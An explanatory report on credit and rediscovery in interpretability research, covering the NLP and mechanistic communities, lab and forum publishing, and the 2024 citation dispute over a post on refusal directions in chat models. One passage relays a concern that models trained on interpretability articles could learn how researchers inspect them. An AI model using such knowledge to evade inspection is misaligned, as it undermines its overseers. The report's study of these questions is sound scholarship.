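# Citation, Rediscovery and Credit in Interpretability Research at AI Labs and Universities

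## Two research communities studying the same models

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the software behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes down what it learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as finding out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, instead of looking only at its outputs.

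Two groups of researchers study how language models work internally. One grew out of computational linguistics around 2016 and publishes mostly at peer-reviewed conferences. The other formed after 2020 around OpenAI, Anthropic and online AI safety forums, and publishes much of its most-read work on company websites and blogs, without outside review. Members of the older group have complained that the younger one keeps rediscovering things they had already published and doesn't cite them. This could also matter for safety, because many in the younger group see their research as a defence against dangerous AI, and if they are repeating old work, they may also be repeating old mistakes.

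### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of learned numbers (the weights), adds a learned offset, and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as turning negative numbers into zero. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the weights, b the offset and f the rule. The output h is the layer's activation for that input, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. The activation changes with each new input, but the weights stay the same after training. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, but each layer still produces a list of numbers for each word.

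A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, which lets researchers talk about directions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Researchers can measure how far an activation h points along a direction v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy layer with three neurons, the activation h = (2, 0, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If sentences about Paris reliably score high along v and other sentences score near zero, a researcher may take v to represent Paris.

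That would still be only a correlation, because the network might compute something that happens to line up with the direction v without using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers pause a run partway through, change the activation along v, let the run continue, and see whether the output changes. Both communities have argued at length about how much a finding is worth before someone has done this test.

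Their other arguments concern credit, which academic publishing normally handles through peer review and related-work sections. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other researchers in the field, usually anonymous ones, before accepting it. These reviewers look for errors and weak evidence, and they can also tell the authors that someone has done the work before. Papers include a related-work section partly for the same reason. The authors use it to list earlier studies of their question and explain what theirs adds. This shows readers what is new and gives the people listed credit that counts when they apply for jobs and grants. Neither safeguard is very reliable, because reviewers miss things and authors mostly list papers they already know about, which tend to be by people they meet.

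### Language researchers from 2016

Researchers studied the internals of neural networks long before either community existed. Barez and colleagues count two early studies among the forerunners. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in a trained network can encode features a person can interpret. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used a standard statistical technique to trace how a small network's internal state changed as it read sentences one word at a time. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), an early survey from the linguistic side, includes a historical note about such precursors.

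*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the present communities formed. It dates the language side of the field to 2016, when natural language processing (NLP) researchers began to publish focused studies of the linguistic structure inside networks. One early question was whether a network trained only on raw text could make a verb agree with a distant subject. Transformers arrived in 2017 and soon beat everything else on the standard language tasks, and many people wanted to know how they worked.

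In 2018, interpretability researchers in NLP got their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, at one of the main NLP conferences. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, counted 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups (*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2019). In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading NLP conferences, added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main meeting. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many of these researchers had previously struggled to find an audience at all.

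By then they had trained small classifiers to read grammatical categories out of activations, matched attention heads to syntactic relations, and found single neurons that tracked sentiment. They had also criticised most of this work themselves, asking whether networks use the patterns that researchers find in them. Saphra and Wiegreffe think anyone in today's mechanistic community would find the work familiar, including its epistemological disputes.

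### Where the word "mechanistic" came from

The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from computer vision. Around 2020, "machine learning" still mostly meant image recognition. Saphra went through the papers at ICML 2020, a large general machine-learning conference, and found that over three times as many referred to the main vision conference as to any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's score for a label, such as "dog" for an image it has labelled "dog".

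In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency methods produced much the same picture after the experimenters scrambled the network's weights. Such results led some of Chris Olah's colleagues at Google Brain to dismiss interpretability altogether. In a 2024 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah recalls a senior colleague saying that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted to give the new work a name that would help people like this colleague see that it was different and might deserve a second look.

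Olah moved to OpenAI, and between March 2020 and April 2021 researchers there published the Circuits articles on circuit analysis in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The plan, as introduced in Distill, was to study every neuron in one vision model of around 10,000, working out what each one did and how it connected to the others. Olah and colleagues describe a family of neurons that respond to curves. They checked in seven ways that the neurons did this. For the most demanding check, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their understanding of how the originals worked, and the replacement behaved much like the originals. By contrast, a saliency map shows where in the image the evidence lies but not how the network arrives at its answer.

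Early in 2021, *Visualizing Weights*, another article in the series, compared a network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions. Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic and switched from images to text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used the comparison to define mechanistic interpretability explicitly as the attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, the way a programmer might recover readable source code from a program file. They started with models that had at most two layers and contained only attention (GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers). In the two-layer models they found attention heads that they named induction heads. These work with other heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and look at what came after it, so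 a model that has just read "ABABA" predicts "B".

Mechanistic interpretability was a new programme in vision, but when it moved to language, other researchers were already doing much the same work. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting split a historical accident, in which a movement with its own technical aims switched fields without engaging the researchers working there. They grant that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier research, which had described predictable attention heads individually but not how pairs of them interact.

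Many of the people who joined after 2021 came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know about any of this, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Popular guides for beginners often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a careful student could work through one without encountering the literature of 2016 to 2020. These circumstances can explain many missing citations without assuming bad faith.

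The linguists' own rules also discouraged people who were used to publishing as soon as they had a result. Until 2024, ACL restricted when authors could post and publicise drafts.

### Four meanings

Out of this history Saphra and Wiegreffe draw four different things that people mean when they call interpretability research "mechanistic":

- Narrow technical: the research finds causal mechanisms inside the network, and with them explains at least part of the way from input to output.
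- Broad technical: the research describes a model's internals, its weights or activations, by any method.
- Narrow cultural: the research comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- Broad cultural: the research is about interpretability, especially of language models.

The narrow technical and narrow cultural definitions of mechanistic interpretability can classify the same work differently. In a 2020 study, Jesse Vig and colleagues altered activations inside language models to find which neurons and attention heads were responsible for gender bias in the output. The study makes a causal claim about internal components, so it clearly meets the technical definition. But Vig and several co-authors had published at ACL venues, so it fails the cultural one. Conversely, someone from the safety forums can train a classifier on a model's activations, make no causal claim, and have the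 result accepted as mechanistic interpretability without objection.

Specialists disagree even about individual cases. Some researchers want to reserve the word for explanations that cover every step from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe think induction heads fail that test because they don't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. But Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which has introduced many newcomers to the field since 2022, lists induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community still had no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description" in April 2026.

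The word "mechanistic" has meanwhile kept spreading. Olah now regards it as an umbrella term. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes moving a whole team from ambitious reverse engineering to tasks with a measurable bearing on safety, and the team still calls its work mechanistic. Some researchers at Anthropic keep the original hope of reading a network like a program, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from that hope. Many NLP researchers have also adopted the label, for reasons that Saphra and Wiegreffe openly say include attracting grants and students.

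### Company or university, linguist or newcomer

The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" is about people, and Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in a footnote how they decide who belongs. They classify a paper by its lead authors, who count as mechanistic if they entered the field through the mechanistic community or the AI safety circles around it, and as NLP if they have close ties to the interpretability researchers at ACL. The classification does not depend on methods or on what the authors call their own work. It roughly matches a joke the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas had made earlier in 2024, that the difference seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

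Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side of the split they describe. Both were publishing on language models in NLP venues by 2019, their account includes their own papers from that year, and they presented it at BlackboxNLP. They therefore have a stake in their claim that mechanistic researchers are often "reinventing" older methods, and the claim needs checking case by case. But Nanda, who comes from the mechanistic side, described the split in largely the same way. He wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability "mostly feels distinct" in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about, and warned readers of his own bias. He also thought mechanistic researchers more often take a single model and a single task and try to understand them completely, a difference of method that Saphra and Wiegreffe play down.

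The mechanistic and NLP communities each include researchers at both AI labs and universities, so the distinction between them is not based on employer. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not fully list who belongs to each community, so this report applies their rule to place some well-known groups below.

| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| NLP interpretability community | Google Research staff who build analysis tools for language models | Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion; Naomi Saphra, at Harvard in 2024 and now at Boston University |
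| Mechanistic interpretability community | OpenAI's Clarity team, which wrote the first Circuits article; Anthropic's interpretability team; Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind | Max Tegmark's group at MIT; Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley |

Google appears in both rows. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020), a Google paper on software for inspecting NLP models, cites the BlackboxNLP proceedings, while Nanda's team, which belongs to the same parent company, came to interpretability through the Circuits work. People forget the university researchers in the lower right cell. Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Steinhardt, who co-wrote two of the best-known early circuit papers, are professors with students and conference deadlines, like other academics.

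Non-profits fit neither column. Redwood Research, which developed a test for circuit explanations, would go in the mechanistic row, and the Allen Institute for AI, where Wiegreffe worked in 2024, in the NLP row. EleutherAI, a non-profit that grew out of an online chat group, is harder to place in either row. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whose 2020 LessWrong post introduced a popular way of reading a model's intermediate predictions, lists no institution.

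The two communities are also less separate than they were. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers onto a panel in 2023, and Mor Geva, whose background is in NLP, helped organise the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, in 2024, alongside Nanda and Tegmark. Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in slides for a talk late that year that mechanistic researchers "rarely attend" ACL meetings or BlackboxNLP. Two years later, Barez and colleagues described scattered communities as converging under the mechanistic label. Their author list is some evidence of this, since it includes Saphra, Geva and a researcher with posts at both MIT and Anthropic.

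If citations are missing because companies publish without peer review, then Tegmark's students at MIT, who submit to conferences, should cite the older NLP literature about as well as Belinkov's do. If they are missing because the two communities read different things, the MIT students should overlook the same papers that Anthropic does, even though their work is reviewed. Comparing an Anthropic article with an ACL paper can't separate these explanations, because the two differ in both review and community. People who know each other also tend to cite each other, so anyone who divides authors by social network should expect few citations between the groups, even if neither has failed to give credit it owed.

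## How labs publish without peer review, and what such articles owe earlier work

A conference reviewer who notices a missing reference can hold a paper back until its authors add it. No outsider can do this to the articles that Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, and nobody can do it to a forum post. Some of the researchers who started publishing this way had previously spent years running a peer-reviewed journal, and they explained publicly why they stopped.

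### Distill's rules and its hiatus

Distill, where the Circuits articles appeared, had most of the features of an academic journal. According to the policy Distill still keeps online, an editor took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether a submission fit the journal, and outside reviewers then had one to three months. Reviewers wrote their comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the journal published them with the article. Readers could also raise problems after publication, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors could show it in the article's margin. Each article had a permanent identifier and a ready-made citation.

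Distill's reviewers judged whether an article advanced discussion in the field, how clearly it was explained, and whether its descriptions matched its results. The policy had no separate test for coverage of earlier work, although reviewers could hardly judge an advance without knowing that work. The policy also let editors publish invited pieces without review if they marked them. Distill introduced Circuits as an experimental thread of invited short articles, so parts of the series may never have had an ordinary review. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the Circuits articles blog posts.

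In July 2021 Distill's editors paused submissions for a year, and they have never resumed them. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had put more than 50 hours each into improving some of the early articles, and then had to accept or reject authors they had been coaching. Critics called it self-promotion when the editors published their own work in the journal, so they held back several of their articles that they thought worth reading. In their hiatus notice (Distill, 2021), they also gave up the journal's founding theory that a formal venue would win academic recognition for unusual kinds of article. They had come to think that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that publishing in a journal didn't persuade conservative ones.

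They now expected most authors to do better by asking colleagues for comments and then publishing the work themselves. They argued that authors have the most at stake in formal review but little control over it, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. When review is informal, the authors chase people up, and the readers want to help someone they know.

Though they were leaving journal review, the editors listed as one of its benefits that it can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. They doubted that journals are good at catching errors, giving junior researchers feedback or promoting equity. But they didn't propose another way to make separate groups read each other's work, and informal review does this poorly because authors ask people they know. If those people don't read the ACL proceedings, they won't mention that a 2019 paper there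 already reported the result.

How much the lack of peer review matters depends on who comments on the work instead. In Anthropic's first long article on transformers, from December 2021, the authors thank about thirty people for comments, conversation or support. Most worked at AI labs or in AI safety, but one was Samuel Bowman, then an NLP professor at New York University.

### Anthropic's articles and updates

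Chris Olah helped draft Distill's hiatus notice, and five months later his team at Anthropic was publishing on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On its home page, the team says it would previously have submitted to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, it followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built stand-alone websites for single projects. The Distill editors had admired Ha's sites because they belonged to no one institution. The editors warned that an article on one organisation's blog can look like that organisation's property and put off outside co-authors. The *Transformer Circuits Thread* clearly belongs to Anthropic, though the team says it is open to collaborations there.

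Before the team publishes a long article, its members and anyone they invite check the work. Emmanuel Ameisen, who led one of the team's two big articles of March 2025, describes the process in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The Utility of Interpretability*. The team first collected the experimental results, had people test them until it believed them, and only then worked on the presentation. It has recently brought in outsiders too. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the article they were commenting on was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

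The authors can also revise an article after release, and they have done so openly. When the team found a bug in the software behind one diagram in the 2021 article, it added a correction showing the old plot next to the new one. In February 2023 Olah added a summary of later findings by other researchers, including work that replicated or extended the original claims. The same article ends with a ready-made reference that lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, so it looks much like a reviewed article in another paper's bibliography.

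The team labels its shorter pieces as unfinished. By mid-2025 the site listed four "preliminary" notes, two "informal" ones and twelve collections of small updates. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague talking for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and adds that some of the points will probably never become papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024) used the same wording. The pieces do get some light checking, and one item in the 2026 issue, on a variant of the sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into separate concepts), lists an editor as well as its three authors. That item credits the idea behind the variant to earlier work in one sentence and refers readers to a full paper for the details.

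### DeepMind's posts and the forums

Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts its informal results on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, and writes up larger projects as preprints or conference papers. When it began a series of progress updates in April 2024, it named Anthropic's updates as the inspiration. It described its own as snippets, including replications and negative results, that hadn't met its standard for a paper.

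On the Alignment Forum and its larger sister site, LessWrong, no referee reads a post before it goes up. Comments and votes start to arrive within hours. Authors can edit a post at any time, and they decide for themselves whether to flag changes, survey earlier work or tell readers how to cite the post. Half-formed ideas therefore appear alongside results that authors will later submit to a conference almost unchanged, and readers have to tell the two apart.

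### Speed, pictures and length

Speed is the obvious attraction of publishing this way. Ameisen mentions an update in which colleagues re-examined an example from one of the March 2025 articles. As far as he could tell, the experiment and its diagram took them a few days. A conference would have taken months to review the work and might well have rejected it as too small.

The long articles take a long time to produce. Team members draw each illustration individually, starting from a whiteboard, with tools built by colleagues who specialise in data visualisation. Ameisen has "spent a good amount of time aligning arrows". He thinks the work is worthwhile because people who would give up on a preprint full of equations keep reading. When somebody at a team meeting asked who had joined at least partly because of one of these articles, everyone raised a hand.

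Conference papers also have page limits. A long paper at an ACL conference gets eight pages before the references, while the article that Dehaene and Naccache discussed has more than sixty figures, many of them interactive online.

Careers also affect whether researchers seek peer review, although the labs don't give this as a reason. Doctoral students need reviewed papers to get their next job, while researchers whose employers already value their work can publish without waiting for review.

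The format seems to attract readers. *new open access journal on visualization and interaction* (2023), a post on an academic statistics blog, suggests that some of Distill's interactive articles may have had more impact than conventional papers on the same topics. If so, an omission in such an article also does more harm, because many newcomers will assume its account of the field is complete. Ameisen's short history of the field goes from Olah's blog to Distill to Transformer Circuits, then to the many groups working today, and leaves out the linguists.

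### The case for keeping results back

Ameisen says the team publishes because it thinks interpretability is important and tractable, and wants more people to work on it. He also concedes a risk that future models, which will train on these articles, might learn from them how researchers inspect models. So far, he says, Anthropic has erred on the side of publishing.

In 2023 people on the safety forums debated another danger, that understanding a model better may also help people build a stronger one. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* made the moderate case for secrecy. It supported interpretability research and acknowledged that restricting it has real downsides, but argued that researchers should stop publishing insights that could significantly advance AI capabilities. They could instead share those insights freely within a network of people from different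 organisations who had committed not to use them to advance capabilities.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* went further and concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. Its example was a new language model architecture whose designers had used tests based on research into induction heads. The case study itself considered this architecture unlikely to become the state of the art or to speed up AI much, and used it only to show that interpretability research can contribute to more capable models.

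Others thought no general rule was possible and that a team should weigh how much each result helps safety against how much it helps people build stronger models. Sceptics doubted that the danger called for special caution. They argued that many people are trying as hard as they can to improve these systems and find it difficult, so a researcher who isn't trying will seldom do it by accident. A defender of caution replied that many machine-learning courses assign Olah's articles. The two sides ended up discussing odds on whether good engineers would name any of those articles among the ten best things to read. Neither side had data on how often interpretability research had improved a model.

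Nobody can cite a result that its finders shared only within a trusted network. An outsider who finds and publishes it a year later has overlooked no public work and deserves priority, however many insiders already knew. But outsiders would spend that year rediscovering known results, and even a careful literature search couldn't prevent this.

### Who has to cite whom

Formally, academics have little obligation to cite unreviewed work. Under ACL's long-standing policy, authors should cite the relevant refereed publications but are excused for not knowing about unpublished work, especially if it is recent or little cited. Anything that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline counts as contemporaneous, so authors needn't run new experiments to compare their work with it. ACL also used to restrict posting drafts between one month before the deadline and the decision.

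The large general machine-learning conferences have similar provisions. NeurIPS 2025, which had a mid-May deadline, treated work that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous. ICLR 2025 allowed a window of about four months and excused authors for not knowing papers that existed only as preprints.

These exemptions help an author who missed an obscure forum post. They are less helpful to one who omits the Transformer Circuits articles, because hardly anyone who studies language model internals could claim not to have heard of them. A reviewer who admires one of these articles can ask why a submission doesn't discuss it, and the author will usually find it easiest to add the discussion. Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper for a reviewed workshop of the linguistic community cites Anthropic's articles and nostalgebraist's LessWrong post alongside ACL papers.

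Labs face much less pressure to cite academic work than academics face to cite labs' work. Readers can ask a lab to add a citation to a 2019 ACL paper, and the lab may well agree, but by then many people have read the version without it.

A short note can earn its authors priority for far less work than a paper would take, even if it carries a disclaimer. Anthropic can tell readers to trust an update less by comparing it to a talk at a lab meeting, but anyone who later publishes the same result still has to cite the update, because it was public first.

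### Whoever claims to be first

The best argument that authors owe a survey of earlier work, even when no reviewer demands one, is that they often claim priority. Someone who writes "we discover" or "we introduce" tells readers that the result holds and also that nobody had published it before. Authors who say they only meant to report the result are believable if they wrote a few paragraphs in a monthly update, but less so if their article comes with a ready-made reference and, as the March 2025 articles did, a polished video for the general public.

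Researchers should look for earlier work before claiming novelty, just as they should run a control experiment before reporting an effect. It is hard to know when to stop looking, because research communities rename things, and a conscientious author can search under one term and miss ten papers that use another. Nobody can find everything, but it is reasonable to expect effort in proportion to the claim. Searching has also become easier now that an author can give a language model a draft and ask it for similar work under other names.

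Someone has to search for earlier work, and the authors are well placed to do it because they know their result best. If they search once, each careful reader doesn't have to. Defenders of quick publication reasonably reply that a crowd can search better, because once the result is posted, whoever knows the missing reference will supply it in the comments. But this only works if the people who know the older literature read the forum, and many of the linguists didn't.

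Finally, the omission has to harm someone. Earlier authors lose credit, and readers miss the warnings in older literature, such as what went wrong the last time people used a method. The harm is sometimes slight, because the earlier work is only loosely related or its authors are already famous. It is greatest when the new article is very widely read and the omitted authors are early in their careers.

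If all of this holds, researchers who claim to be first should survey earlier work as widely as their claim requires. Those who make no such claim can skip the survey, but to be honest about their sources, they still have to name the work they knowingly built on, whether they publish in a journal or on a blog.

Authors can meet their duty to earlier work without a referee. In the 2021 article, Anthropic's team discussed earlier studies of attention heads, said it couldn't do justice to the wider literature on BERT (an influential language model from 2018) and pointed readers to a review of it. The team also said that most of its mathematical observations weren't new, and named a paper that had derived the same structure. In the 2026 article that Dehaene and Naccache discussed, the team traced its main tool to nostalgebraist's post and several later papers. Whether such sections cite the right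 work can only be settled method by method.

### The refusal post of April 2024

Participants in a dispute on LessWrong used this argument in the spring of 2024. Andy Arditi and colleagues, working in a mentoring programme with Neel Nanda as a supervisor, had posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The post was about how chat models internally represent refusal of requests that their developers consider harmful. It mentioned some earlier research and ended with a section headed "Citing this work", but it did not mention *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others that also dealt with refusal.

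Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, complained in the comments and passed on a statement from Zou. They argued that the paper and its code had already shown much the same thing, and said that Arditi had talked to Zou about the paper months before. Zou wrote that people generally regard knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments as plagiarism or citation misconduct, but allowed that norms are weaker for a blog post. The comment's score quickly fell to minus 18.

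Arditi denied that the work was a duplicate. The team had read the relevant section of the paper before writing, had concluded that its own finding was different, and hadn't known about the demonstration in the code. But Arditi fully accepted the criticism about the missing citation. The team had always planned a related-work section for the eventual paper, and Arditi apologised for overlooking it in the post. By 29 April the team had added one and deleted "Citing this work" to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. The next day, Arditi noted that the explicit request for a citation was added to the complaint only after the first reply, and called the request "highly reasonable".

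Another researcher, who had posted on the same subject before either group, thought the new work went beyond both earlier efforts. The researcher agreed that a paper should cite *Representation Engineering*, but wanted people to be free to post research updates on a forum without a thorough literature review.

Hendrycks accepted this only if people posting such updates didn't expect citations. He argued that they couldn't present a post as an academic product and then skip the related work. Allowing that would start "a race to the bottom", with researchers posting notes every day to claim ideas and others feeling pressure to keep up. Nanda had meanwhile agreed on X that the paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage would resolve the matter, and that the omission was not a serious fault if everybody treated LessWrong as a place for rough drafts.

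The authors claimed credit by inviting citations, so they owed an account of earlier work, and both sides eventually agreed on that. The case differs from the missing ACL citations because Arditi's team had read the paper and drawn inspiration from it, so they could have cited it without a literature search. Both groups also moved in AI safety circles and knew each other, so neither ignorance nor a divide between communities can explain the omission. Arditi says the team would have written the section for a paper but overlooked it for a post. That is one person's account of one post, but it suggests that even people who know the literature can leave out references when they write in an informal format.

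Hendrycks's condition would be hard to enforce. Later researchers who know of a public result have to mention it whether or not its authors asked, so deleting a heading that invites citations doesn't stop people from citing the work. Adding a related-work section did more for the people the post had left out than deleting the heading did.

One dispute can't show whether a race to the bottom is under way. Quick posts also save work. In a comment on a different forum post, Arditi reported that his team had run the same kind of analysis on the same model, with extremely similar results, and saw no need to write them up now that somebody else had. This is efficient for readers, but it gives a student who needs the publication a reason to post sooner next time and spend less time on the related work.

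A complaint in the comment section got the reference added within days, much faster than a conference would have. But the complaint had to come from someone who read the forum and didn't mind losing votes there. Hendrycks had organised machine-learning conferences and had already asked for better coverage of related work in a comment on a 2023 post about steering. He wrote that people ganged up on him nearly every time he raised academic standards on LessWrong. A linguist in the same position would first have had to come across the post.

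## What counts as rediscovery

Andy Arditi's team had read the paper that its refusal post left out. Other authors with missing citations may never have seen the older work, and some of that work may turn out to be about something else. People who complain about credit tend to call all of this "reinventing", but it covers several different things:

- Rediscovery: researchers find a result again without knowing that it was already public.
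- Simultaneous discovery: two groups reach the same result independently at about the same time.
- Renaming: researchers give a new term to an idea that already has one.
- Adaptation: researchers move a known method to a new kind of model, data or purpose.
- Knowing omission: researchers leave out closely related work that they knew about.

These can overlap. A team that rediscovers a method will usually rename it too, because it doesn't know the old name. Any of them can leave a credit gap, meaning that a work receives less acknowledgement than it deserves. Only knowing omission can amount to plagiarism, and even then the authors may have forgotten, as Arditi said his team did.

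### Four tests

The first question in classifying a case is whether the two groups performed the same mathematical operation. Formulas that look different can be equivalent. For example, one team might score an activation h by computing v·h + b, where v·h measures how far h points along a direction v and b is a fixed number. Another team might first subtract the average activation m and compute v·(h − m). That equals v·h − v·m, and v·m is also a fixed number, so the second team is using the first team's method with b = −v·m.

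Two teams can also describe their experiments in similar words when they tested different operations. Both might report that they "changed the activation along v", when one added v to every activation and the other removed each activation's component along v by computing h − (v·h)v. For example, if h = (2, 0, 1) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score v·h is 2. Adding v raises the score to 3, while removing the component along v lowers it to 0. If the score is already 0, adding v raises it to 1 and the removal changes nothing.

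The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), used a looser standard. He counted independent discoveries as the same if the people involved, or informed colleagues, regarded them as functionally equivalent. This works well within one field but less well when the informed colleagues belong to two communities that disagree about whether the discoveries are equivalent, which is a good reason to look at the formulas first.

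The second test is whether the groups studied the same object. A formula that works on a vision model may fail on a language model, and a finding about a small network may not hold for a large one.

Third, could the later authors have found the earlier work? Some results never become public. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. A published result can also be hard to find if it appeared in an unfamiliar venue or under another name. Garfield's *Citation Indexing* (1979) describes an index that links papers through their references, so that a searcher can follow an idea even when its vocabulary changes. Such an index helps much less if two communities rarely cite each other, because there are few links to follow.

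Finally, it matters whether the later authors acknowledged the earlier work and credited it with the right contribution. If the introduction cites twelve references only to show that interpretability has attracted much interest, readers won't learn that one of them already contains the new paper's main method.

A case that passes the first three tests but fails the last has a credit gap. However, the tests can't establish what the authors knew. To learn that, somebody has to ask them or find an email or an earlier draft.

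### Why discoveries repeat

Repeated discovery is common in every science. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a list of some 150 cases that two other sociologists compiled by 1922. He thought discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people pay attention to the problem. Two communities that study transformers with the same mathematics should therefore often reach the same results without anyone copying or being unusually careless.

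Merton also objected to calling all such duplication wasteful, though he granted that it may be for routine problems that any competent researcher would solve. For hard problems, nobody knows how many people have to try before one succeeds, so a funder who supports only one attempt may get no solution. Published results can also go unnoticed, and Merton described rediscovery as resending a signal that got lost in the noise of science. Independent discovery is also some evidence that a result is true, although people have independently made the same mistake.

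Most of these benefits require someone to notice that the two results are the same. If one group calls its finding by a new name and doesn't know about the other, readers see two unrelated papers, and neither confirms the other. Merton's example came from his own subject, where scholars had pointed out many times that discoveries repeat, and had then forgotten it. The idea had hardly developed in at least a century and a half.

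He also noticed how badly scientists react when told that their best work is "only" a rediscovery. That probably explains some of the heat in arguments about interpretability, where a claim of reinvention can sound like an accusation of dishonesty.

### The better-known party gets the credit

Credit for a repeated discovery doesn't necessarily go to whoever made it first. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. One laureate described a physicist who had tried to get an experiment done and found nobody willing. Three others later did it and won the Nobel Prize, which left the physicist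 "a footnote," in the laureate's words.

The laureates were testifying against their own interest, which makes them more believable than aggrieved rivals would be. Their stories don't measure the size of the effect, but Merton's 1988 article comes closer to doing so. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back from a fully shared project. The methods paper, with Hubby's name first, had collected about 310 citations, and the results paper, with Lewontin's name first, about 525. Lewontin and Hubby blamed the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read the papers. They may be right, though biologists might also have more reason to cite a result than a method.

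Hubby was also well known, but among biochemical geneticists, so which name is more famous depends on the reader. To someone who came to interpretability through AI safety, Anthropic is the famous name, and a linguist with ten years of ACL papers may be unknown. For a long-standing ACL member, the reverse may be true.

Merton thought the effect could still be good for science as a whole, because more people read a finding when it comes from someone eminent. When a well-known lab repeats a neglected result, others may finally use it. The earlier authors can benefit too if the lab cites them. Merton later made a similar correction himself, admitting that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that "the paper should have appeared under joint authorship".

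### Too familiar to cite

Authors sometimes leave a source uncited because they assume their readers know it. Few people who train a network by gradient descent cite Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who described the method in 1847. In the foreword to Garfield's book, Merton calls this "obliteration by incorporation". Newer readers don't know the source, and they tend to credit whoever first explained the idea to them, so someone who only passed it on can get credit for inventing it.

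One way to check an excuse for a missing citation is to ask whether the intended readers would recognise the source anyway. In his 1988 article, Merton says that many such omissions are really tacit citations, which knowledgeable colleagues can recognise. Newcomers whose reading lists began in 2021 could not have recognised a tacit citation to a 2018 linguistics paper.

The other check is the older paper's citation record. A work has to become prominent before people can take it for granted, so its citations should rise and then fall while its idea stays in use. If they never rose, people overlooked the work. The distinction is easy to get wrong. Merton, who proposed it, believed that obliteration by incorporation explained the neglect of his early work on focus groups, but the citations fit better with a paper that lay dormant for years until somebody revived it.

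### Two imaginary cases

Suppose a vision group publishes a formula in 2017 for measuring how much each part of an image contributes to a network's answer, and in 2021 a language group publishes the same formula for the words in a sentence. The language group has adapted the formula if it knew the vision paper, and rediscovered it if it didn't. Either way, it has found out something new, because nobody knew whether the formula would work on text.

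The language group may have needed a new idea to decide what to feed into the formula, because a researcher can make a pixel one per cent brighter, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The group can claim to be the first to explain text this way, but not to have introduced the formula, and once somebody points out the vision paper, it should say so in the next version. If both papers had appeared in the same month, the two groups would have discovered the formula simultaneously, and neither would have had anything to cite.

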